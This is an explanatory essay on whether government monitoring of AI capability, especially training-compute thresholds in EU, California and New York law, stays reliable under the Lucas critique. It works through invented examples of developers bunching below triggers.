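# Does AI capability monitoring survive the Lucas critique once developers anticipate it?

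## What do governments measure about AI, and what do they use the measurements for?

Capability monitoring means tracking what artificial intelligence systems can do, who builds them and how widely people use them. Governments rely on a fairly small set of measures: the amount of computation used to train a model, its test scores, the share of firms that use AI, and whatever developers disclose about their own systems. Officials interpret these measures using past regularities, the best known being that models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. Several laws now impose duties on developers based on these measures, so a developer that expects to be covered has a reason to change how it trains, tests or reports. The past regularities may not survive that change. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship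 estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adapt to the policy.

### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should monitor AI systematically goes back to Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at the AI developer Anthropic. They complained that facial recognition, doctored video and biased language software had caught governments off guard, although researchers had worked on the underlying techniques in public for years. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they convened experts occasionally, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard.

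Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They wanted governments to do both for systems already on the market and for research still under way, using test results, publication counts, computing costs and data on adoption. Their confidence came partly from scaling laws, the regular curves that link a model's size and computation to its performance. They thought these curves could roughly predict how systems that nobody had built yet would perform, much as Moore's law had let officials plan for cheaper computing.

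Two features of the proposal look different in 2026. First, it required no privileged access. Governments would analyse what an ordinary customer could buy and what researchers had published, whereas today's rules depend much more heavily on what developers report about themselves. Second, measurement was meant to give governments influence as well as information. Official rankings of the fairest systems, for instance, would push companies to compete for the top places. There was a precedent in Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that found commercial face-analysis software performed unevenly across genders and skin tones, after which IBM updated its product. That adaptation was welcome because the product itself improved. But a company can also respond to a measurement by improving only the number, and the 2021 paper says much less about that possibility.

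### Compute, loss and test scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts can estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training, and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. By this method, a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. Analysts can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Fifty thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶.

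Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. Post-training is everything after that, including practice on selected examples (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes post-training as using far less computation than pretraining. That was a fair description of earlier models, but developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

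Researchers and regulators count training compute differently. Researchers' estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act counts all the computation that goes into improving a model before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation (using one model to write training material for another) as an example. New York's definition covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and does not mention synthetic data. One model can therefore have three compute figures, each correct under its own definition, and a developer that shifts work from one phase to another will change some of these figures but not others.

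Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of about 2.1, and raising that chance to one in four lowers the loss to about 1.4. Loss falls quite smoothly as training compute rises.

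A model's practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual improvement until the answers are exactly right. The article replies that exact answers are often what people care about. On either view, a regulator who knows a model's compute, or even its loss, still has to find out what the model can do.

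A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The tests range from multiple-choice exams to long practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. They can write better instructions, give it tools, let it work for longer, train it briefly on similar tasks or allow more attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time on a single attempt will succeed about 89 per cent of the time if the same model is given ten independent attempts and there is a reliable way of recognising a correct answer. An outsider who sees only a low score therefore cannot tell whether it reflects a weak model or testers who made little effort to elicit its ability.

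Individual tests also stop distinguishing between models once most models answer nearly everything correctly. A capability index addresses this by combining many tests on one scale. A common method, borrowed from the marking of school exams, gives every model an ability *C* and every test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A statistician then picks the values that best fit all known scores. Even if an old model and a new one were never given the same test, the index can compare them through other models that were given both tests. The index also depends on every choice about elicitation behind the original scores.

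### Who collects the numbers

Developers measure their own training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that lawmakers still like the measure because it is a simple quantity that a developer can estimate before training and an inspector can check afterwards. Only well-funded companies reach the high values, so small firms and universities stay out of scope. The article also reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, the leading developers would go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half.

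Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, run their own tests. Both have relied mainly on agreements with developers for access to models before release. US states have begun to build similar capacity. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) describes a centre at Binghamton University that will use computing power from a state programme, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing.

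Outsiders get most of their detail from developers' disclosures, which include system cards (the long documents that companies publish with a new model), safety policies and incident reports. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary.

Statistical offices measure AI adoption. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and Eurostat asks European firms with ten or more staff a similar question once a year. These figures come from users, so a developer has less direct control over them. They are also a very indirect measure of what the most advanced models can do.

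Outside audits are the newest source. An auditor inspects a company's controls and reports whether they work. Whether the controls work is a separate question from how capable the model is, but an auditor with good access will learn a good deal about both.

### The rules in December 2026

The table sets out the main instruments. A trigger is the value of a measurement at which a legal duty or restriction begins.

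| Instrument | Measurement and trigger | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
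| New York RAISE Act | Same two triggers as California | Similar duties, plus registration with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US pre-release framework | Government access to leading models | Up to 30 days of access before release | Voluntary, since June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Companies' own controls, with outside audits | No legal consequence | Voluntary, since 29 September 2026 |

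The European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will pass them, but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act allows fines for these developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

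New York's law is close to California's but stricter in some ways. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the text that the New York State Legislature adopted gives them 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. But the company sets its own capability thresholds, and it may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security if it describes and justifies the redactions.

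The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Chip Dispatch instead gave November 2026, when registration opened. Illinois has its own law, which starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because their laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

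In October 2023, before the states acted, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, but the state laws still use the same threshold.

Federal policy now relies on arrangements that are voluntary to varying degrees. An executive order of June 2026 set up the pre-release framework and explicitly did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

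The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out, "super intelligence" here is simply the President's preferred name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment
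- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of that month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

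### Description, triggers and limits

A developer's reasons to adapt depend on what a government does with a measurement. Governments use measurements in three broad ways, each with higher stakes for the developer than the one before.

The mildest use is description. A statistical office publishes the share of firms that use AI, or a ministry compares the country's research output with its neighbours'. Much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed was of this kind. No one's duties depend on these figures, so there is little reason to distort them to influence the government. Companies may still have a reason to distort their test scores, because they advertise them to customers and investors whether or not officials look at them.

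Governments also use measurements to trigger closer scrutiny, as the EU, California and New York do with training compute. Compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the regulator cares about, and crossing the threshold brings paperwork, testing and exposure to penalties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a first filter and warns against using it for more than that. It also calls for a way to update the threshold as better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires. How well the filter works once developers plan around it is a separate dispute.

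The maximum fines attached to triggers vary widely. New York can fine developers with more than $500 million in revenue up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine is thus at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, a weak reason to redesign a training run. The European maximum is 3 per cent, at least fifteen times as large a share. Triggers also burden developers in other ways, because evaluations take staff and time, and published results can embarrass them. In New York, a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises modest.

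The strictest use of measurement is to decide whether a developer may train or release a model at all. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends capability tracking for this purpose. It argues that governments need to know when to step in, and should do so before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. It also acknowledges that existing tests often miss important capabilities, which is a problem if such decisions depend on them. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources of AI companies, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). When governments use measurements this way,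 a developer risks losing or delaying a product. Anthropic's two withdrawn models were off the market for nearly three weeks in June, and for a company of that size such an interruption matters far more than a million-dollar fine.

Governments also put existing measurements to new uses. In 2018, researchers were charting training compute to describe the field. By 2023 the US government was using it to decide who had to report, by 2024 the EU had written it into law as a basis for presuming risk, and New York's proposal would have the state limit computing resources directly. A developer that looks ahead will respond to the use it expects, which may be stricter than the current one. Mascellino reports that the accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre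 expansion* (2026) reports that Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The six companies therefore have a reason to consider a possible law when they set January's internal standards and choose what their auditors will measure.

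## Why would a measured relationship break when developers expect rules based on it?

Many measured relationships depend on choices that people made under the rules of the time. Training compute and capability have risen together partly because of how developers divided their budgets between larger training runs and better methods. A duty that applies only to large runs gives developers a reason to shift money toward better methods, and the same amount of compute may then produce a more capable model. Even if developers follow the rules and report their compute accurately, a regulator who relies on the old relationship can underestimate what their models can do.

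### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. In simplified form, each model was an equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output and employment, x(t) is policy, such as a tax rate, and ε(t) is a random shock. θ is a list of fixed numbers that describe how strongly people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they put each policy's future path of x into the equation, kept θ the same, and compared the resulting paths of y.

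Lucas objected to keeping θ the same. The numbers in θ summarise decisions, such as when a firm buys machines or how much a family saves. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend partly on how the government usually behaves. Lucas therefore described policy as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where λ is a list of numbers that define the rule and η(t) is a random departure from it. He then made θ depend on λ:

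y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Changing λ now affects both the policy people face and how they respond to it. The standard method accounted for the first effect but ignored the second. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

In economics, a regime is the set of rules, and expectations about rules, under which people generated the data. A reduced-form relationship is a statistical pattern measured without modeling the choices behind it, and it may hold only within one regime. A structural parameter, such as a technical constraint or a cost, stays the same when the policy changes.

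Lucas agreed that the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to get better. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often, paid little attention to data from before 1947 and corrected for their recent errors. But he denied that this success showed anything about policies that no government had yet tried. Similarly, an agency that updates its curve of compute against capability every few months may track the field closely for years while the rules stay the same, but that record is weak evidence about what will happen once a costly duty depends on the curve.

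He also recognised that θ can drift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as technological change. This matters for AI because training methods keep improving. If a better algorithm lets the same amount of compute produce a better model this year, the regulator's curve needs updating, but not because of the Lucas critique. The critique applies only to the part of the change that would not have happened without the rule or the expectation of one.

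### Inflation and output

Lucas's best-known example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The curve fitted the data well until the end of the 1960s, and many economists took it to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's explanation, the pattern comes from a mistake that producers cannot avoid. A producer sees the price of its own goods rise but does not immediately know whether demand for those goods has gone up or all prices are rising. Producing more is profitable only in the first case, because in the second its costs will rise too. The producer guesses that the truth is in between and increases output a little. Inflation therefore raises output only when it is higher than people expected.

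Suppose that output above its normal level, in per cent, is 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). For many years inflation has averaged 2 per cent, with some ups and downs, and everyone expects 2 per cent. A statistician who plots the data will find

output = 0.5 × inflation − 1

This line may fit the data very well. It predicts that inflation of 6 per cent would raise output by 2 per cent, so the government adopts 6 per cent inflation. In the first year it may get some of the gain. But producers soon expect 6 per cent, and then output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. The new data will fit the line output = 0.5 × inflation − 3. The slope is the same, but the line has dropped by 2, which is the gain the government hoped for. In Lucas's notation, the average inflation rate belongs to λ and the constant in the line belongs to θ.

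The slope can also change. In the model, it depends on how much of the variance in unexpected price changes comes from a producer's own market and how much from general inflation. If each contributes half, and a producer would raise output by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its own relative price, the slope is 0.5. If the government then makes inflation more erratic without changing its average, and the variance from general inflation triples, the producer's own market accounts for only a quarter of the total. Producers sensibly respond less to price rises, and the slope falls to 0.25.

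American data in the 1970s fit this account better than the idea of a menu. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) recall in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* that inflation reached 12 per cent at the end of 1974 and unemployment reached about 9 per cent soon afterwards. They distinguish two readings of Lucas's paper, as advice on how to build models and as an explanation of what went wrong in the 1970s. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, attributed most of what went wrong to other causes. Lucas's argument can be logically right even if the effect it describes was small in a particular decade, and economists have since tested the size of that effect on many kinds of data.

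### Earlier versions of the idea

Lucas himself said that earlier economists had at least implied most of what was in his essay. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace its advice to modellers back to the economist Ragnar Frisch. In a 1938 memorandum criticising a set of statistical models of the business cycle, Frisch introduced the idea of autonomy, which is the extent to which a relationship still holds when other things in the economy change.

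Frisch's student Trygve Haavelmo explained autonomy with a car. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), he imagined someone measuring how the top speed of a car on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The measurements might be accurate enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the relationship would fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, and the driver would learn nothing from it about how the car works. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe parts of the mechanism whatever happens to the rest. Haavelmo called a relationship derived from several others "confluent", and noted that it can never be more autonomous than the relationships that went into it.

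He also noticed why economists were so often tempted by relationships with little autonomy. Data tend to look simpler than theory suggests they should. A theory might include five causes, but if two are enough to fit the data, the researcher drops the other three. Those three may still be real, but may have barely changed during the period or have changed in step with the two the researcher kept. When they start to change independently, the simple relationship appears to break for no reason.

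Other economists developed the point before Lucas. In *Interview with James Heckman*, the economist says he learned how to evaluate policy from three earlier thinkers, Frisch, Haavelmo and Jacob Marschak. Marschak argued in 1953 that forecasters don't need to know the underlying structure if it stays the same, but do need to know it to predict the effect of changing it. In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz gave the clearest definition of a structural relationship, as one that stays the same under a stated class of interventions. By this definition, a relationship is structural only for particular interventions, so one that survives a change in tax rates may fail under a change in property law. The compute measure likewise needs testing against each use a regulator has in mind.

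Lucas's contribution was mostly about expectations. He took from John Muth the assumption of rational expectations, under which people's forecasts match, on average, the policy they actually live under. This assumption turned a general warning into predictions about when θ would change and in which direction. Lucas thought an outsider cannot predict how people will respond to a new policy without knowing what they expect, but he did not think people worked out the policy instantly. The few companies that train the largest AI models probably know more about coming rules than the households in Lucas's examples, since they employ lawyers and lobbyists to follow rule changes.

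### A developer facing a compute trigger

A small example with invented numbers shows how the same thing could happen with training compute. Let *k* measure compute on a logarithmic scale that starts at 10²⁵ operations, so that *k* = 0 means 10²⁵ and *k* = 1 means 10²⁶, the trigger in the American state laws. Let *e* measure algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It is on the same kind of scale, so that *e* = 1 means methods ten times as efficient as some starting point. Capability is then

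*c* = *k* + *e*

A tenfold increase in compute counts the same as a tenfold improvement in methods. Combining the two gives "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

Both are expensive, and each further step costs more than the last. Let the total cost be (*k*² + *e*²)/2. A developer that wants a given capability at the lowest cost will split the work evenly, with *k* = *e* = *c*/2. Every developer does this, so a regulator who plots capability against compute sees a perfect straight line:

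*c* = 2*k*

The line leaves out efficiency, and adding it would not improve the fit because efficiency has always moved in step with compute. Haavelmo warned about this kind of unexpected simplicity.

The regulator now wants to monitor every model with a capability of 2 or more. On the line, a capability of 2 corresponds to *k* = 1, so the regulator imposes a duty on all models above that level. Complying costs a developer 0.25.

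Without the rule, a developer that wants a capability of 2.8 would choose *k* = 1.4 and *e* = 1.4, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations with methods 25 times as efficient as the starting point. Its cost would be (1.96 + 1.96)/2 = 1.96. With the rule, it can avoid the duty by staying at *k* = 1 and raising efficiency to *e* = 1.8, or about 63 times the starting point. This costs (1 + 3.24)/2 = 2.12, which is 0.16 more. Since the duty would cost 0.25, the developer stays at *k* = 1.

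A regulator using the old line will estimate that this developer's model has a capability of 2.0, when its true capability is 2.8. The difference of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale means about six times as much effective compute. A developer that wants a higher capability, 3.2, would have to pay an extra 0.36 to stay at *k* = 1. That is more than the duty costs, so this developer crosses the trigger and goes back to splitting the work evenly.

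| Capability the developer wants | Compute without the rule (*k*) | Extra cost of staying at *k* = 1 | Compute with the rule (*k*) | Capability on the old line | True capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 | None | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The extra cost of staying is always (*c*/2 − 1)², so every developer that wants between 2 and 3 ends up at exactly *k* = 1. Economists call this bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a trigger and too few just beyond it. In the example, no one trains a model with *k* between 1 and 1.5. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to adapt banking rules to AI, reports that bank supervisors have seen something similar and warns that fixed thresholds invite strategic behaviour around them.

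The old line still works far below the trigger and far above it. It fails at *k* = 1, where the regulator most needs it, because models there now range in capability from 2 to 3. The most capable have ten times the effective compute that the regulator would expect. The equation *c* = *k* + *e* still holds. A regulator who could observe both efficiency and compute would predict every model's capability correctly, before and after the rule, because that equation describes what the technology can do and involves no decision by the developer. The line *c* = 2*k* also depends on the developer's decision to split the work evenly between compute and efficiency, which made sense only while compute carried no extra duty. A speaker in a discussion among economists, recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, made the same point. The speaker suggested that an underlying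 parameter may carry over into a new economic regime, while the average value of one variable for a given value of another changes.

Even *c* = *k* + *e* could fail if the underlying technology changed. If a new method worked only in very large training runs, for example, efficiency would depend on compute and the simple sum would no longer hold. Haavelmo thought autonomy was always relative in this way, since a researcher can usually find a deeper relationship beneath the current one.

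Even a duty that costs little to comply with can make the line surprisingly inaccurate. If complying cost only 0.01, a twenty-fifth as much, developers that want up to 2.2 would still stay at *k* = 1, and the largest error would be 0.2, or a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute. The largest error shrinks only fivefold on the logarithmic scale because a developer loses almost nothing by moving a short distance from its preferred mix, so even a weak incentive is enough to move it.

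### If the rule also lowers the target

The example assumes that each developer has decided how capable a model it wants and will find some way to build it. A company racing to match a competitor's product might behave like this. Others would settle for a less capable model if the rule made capability more expensive.

Suppose instead that each unit of capability earns a developer 1.4. With no rule, it still chooses *k* = 1.4 and *e* = 1.4, for a capability of 2.8. If it stays at *k* = 1, it leaves efficiency at 1.4, because any further efficiency would cost more per unit than the 1.4 it earns, and it accepts a capability of 2.4. This lowers its profit by 0.08 compared with having no rule, which is again less than the cost of the duty.

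The regulator's error is now 0.4, or about 2.5 times the effective compute, instead of six times, but more developers stay at the trigger. For example, a developer that earns 1.6 per unit would have built a model with a capability of 3.2, and it crossed the trigger when its target was fixed. Now it stays at *k* = 1 with a capability of 2.6, because its loss from doing so is only 0.18.

In this version, the rule has reduced what developers build, which may have been part of its purpose. If the first developer had cut its target further, to 2.0, it would have ended up on the old line, and the regulator's estimate would have been correct. How badly a trigger distorts the measurement depends on whether developers respond by changing their methods or by lowering their targets. A regulator cannot tell which from the compute figures alone, since all these models have a reported *k* of 1.

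The example also assumes that developers can improve efficiency whenever they want. If better methods come mainly from luck, or from published research that everyone can use, developers are less able to use efficiency as a substitute, and the measured relationship will hold up better.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who write about AI policy mention Goodhart's law more often than the Lucas critique. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, because certain measures of it had moved closely with national income and hence with inflation. Each country chose the measure with the most stable record. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the chosen measures. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern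 in the data usually breaks down when the authorities start to rely on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and he based it on limited observation, without a theory like the one behind Lucas's essay.

Some evidence for the pattern comes from a 1985 comparison of several developed economies, described in a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*. In each country, the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the other measures.

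Goodhart's original argument was closer to Lucas's than the slogan suggests. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes a fuller passage in which Goodhart says past relationships depended on the policy aims of the time, so no one could rely on them if those aims changed. Steele's own example is a government that notices births follow wedding ring sales and tries to slow population growth by restricting those sales. He considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than Lucas's critique, because Lucas left economists the option of modeling people's reactions directly.

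According to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. A familiar case is a school that drills its pupils for one exam and neglects everything else.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can stop tracking what a regulator cares about. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas originally discussed, but the categories help show where the Lucas critique fits.

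- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects cases with a high value of the proxy also selects for luck. If luck and ability contribute equally to the variance of test scores, a model that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better than average.
- **Extremal.** The relationship was never accurate far outside the range of the original data. A curve fitted to training runs of up to 10²⁵ operations may simply be wrong at 10²⁷. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this a "change in regime", by which they mean a different range of values and not a different set of rules.
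- **Causal.** The regulator's own action breaks the link. Their example is a planner who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.
- **Adversarial.** Someone else with different goals breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

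The first two groups can occur when no one responds to the regulator, so they are separate from the Lucas critique. The developer in the compute example belongs in the fourth group, since its goals differ from the regulator's and its response breaks the link. But "adversarial" is a misleading word for its behaviour, because it reports its compute truthfully, complies with the law and picks the cheapest way to build its product. Similarly, producers who learn to expect 6 per cent inflation are not trying to break the Phillips curve. The Lucas critique covers ordinary adjustments like these as well as deliberate manipulation.

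Lucas's critique and Goodhart's law each cover cases that the other does not. Lucas's argument applies to any change in policy, even one that gives the statistic no official role. A temporary tax credit, for example, can change the relationship between profits and investment even if no one has set a target for either. Goodhart points out that his law is broader in that it also covers the authorities. Officials who have announced a target want to show success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

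Writers on AI often describe the problem as gaming. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), for example, argues that once compute becomes a target, companies will game it in ways that weaken its link to security risks. That may well happen, but describing the problem as gaming suggests stricter checks on reported figures, which work only against false reports.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model false reporting. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and publishes it. People who face the formula later can misstate their data at a cost, and they do so until misstating a little more would cost as much as it gains them. If the formula multiplies the measured quantity by *b*, and misstating it by an amount *a* costs *ma*²/2, each person misstates by *b*/*m* and the prediction is wrong by *b*²/*m*. Suppose a developer wants to look less capable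 and gains 1 for every unit by which its predicted capability falls. With the old line, *b* = 2. If *m* = 8, the developer understates its compute by 0.25 and the regulator's estimate is too low by 0.5.

Better auditing raises *m*. Doubling *m* halves the error, and perfect auditing would remove it. In the earlier example, however, the estimate was wrong by 0.8 even though every figure was correct. Perfect auditing would not change that error, because the developer at *k* = 1 really did use 10²⁶ operations.

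A rule can still be useful after the relationship behind it breaks. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes attempts to distinguish cases in which pursuing a proxy still serves the real goal from cases in which it does harm. In the second version of the example, the trigger became a worse measure, but it also led the developer to cut its capability from 2.8 to 2.4, which a cautious regulator might want.

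### Before the rule takes effect

People respond to rules they expect as well as to rules in force. Lucas used a tax credit for buying new machinery to show how much this can matter. Earlier economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms expected each one to last for ever. But governments often introduce a credit in a slump because they expect a temporary one to persuade firms to invest now instead of later. Using a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, Lucas calculated that a credit that came often but never lasted would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that was typically absent for five years and then present for one would have about four and a half times the effect.

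The credit also affects investment in years when it is not offered. A firm that expects a credit next year has a reason to wait, because any machine it buys today will lose value when new ones become cheaper. When credits come and go, firms invest differently in the years without one than they would if they thought no government would ever offer a credit. A statistician who treated those years as normal would therefore be mistaken.

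The same applies to a compute trigger that a legislature is still debating. The developer that wants a capability of 2.8 must decide how much to spend on better methods before it knows whether the duty will become law. If it splits the work evenly, it risks having to pay 0.25 later. If it shifts towards efficiency now, it pays 0.16 for certain. It will therefore shift if it thinks the chance of the law passing is above 0.16/0.25, or 64 per cent. The developer that wants 2.4 would pay only 0.04 to shift, so it will do so if the chance is above 16 per cent. If both shift and the bill then fails, the regulator's records will contain models at *k* = 1 with capabilities of 2.4 and 2.8, from a period in which no duty applied.

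This creates a problem for a government that announces a rule first and chooses the exact number later. Suppose it publishes a provisional trigger of *k* = 1, intended to catch models with a capability of 2 or more, and promises to set the final figure using the next year's data. Developers start adjusting at once, because the models they train this year will still be on sale when the duty begins. Those who want a capability between 2 and 3 all move to *k* = 1. If their targets are evenly spread, the average capability at *k* = 1 rises from 2.0 to 2.5. An official who relies on this average will conclude that *c* = 2.5*k* and lower the trigger to 0.8. But developers will then adjust to 0.8, and those who want a capability of up to 2.6 will find it cheaper to stay there than to comply. The rule will still miss many of the models it was meant to catch, even though the official used the most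 recent data. To calculate that the trigger should be at *k* = 0.5, a regulator would have to know the developers' costs and model their choices.

The announcement can also distort the data in the opposite direction. If the final rule will exempt existing models, developers have a reason to bring forward their largest training runs, and compute will be unusually high in the year before the rule. If developers know that this year's figures will set next year's trigger, they also have a reason to make capability appear to need a lot of compute, because they would like a high trigger. They might delay their most efficient models until the official has finished.

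This last possibility points to a weakness in Lucas's own approach. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended is also open to the Lucas critique. The method estimates how people behave under one rule, then uses the results to choose a better one. But if people can see that a government chooses rules this way, they will have expected the change, and their behaviour during estimation will already reflect it. Grossman responds by modelling the government's choices too. For AI, this would mean treating the process by which officials revise a trigger as part of the regime, since developers can study that process as easily as they can read the current law.

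Data from before anyone expected a rule avoid these problems, but for training compute that period probably ended with Biden's executive order of October 2023, if not before. Trump's revocation of the order did not restore the earlier conditions, because by then developers had good reason to expect similar rules. The older data also become less useful with age, because they come from developers who had no rule to avoid triggering and whose methods have since been improved.

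Lucas thought a government would make prediction harder by keeping its plans secret to preserve its data. When policy changes follow no announced pattern, people learn about them gradually and respond in ways that an outsider cannot foresee. If the government explains a new rule and people understand it, their response is at least systematic, and the government has some hope of estimating it from responses to earlier rules. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". A surprise trigger would also work only once, because developers would plan every later training run knowing that the government might impose another without warning.

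## Does training compute still indicate capability once duties depend on it?

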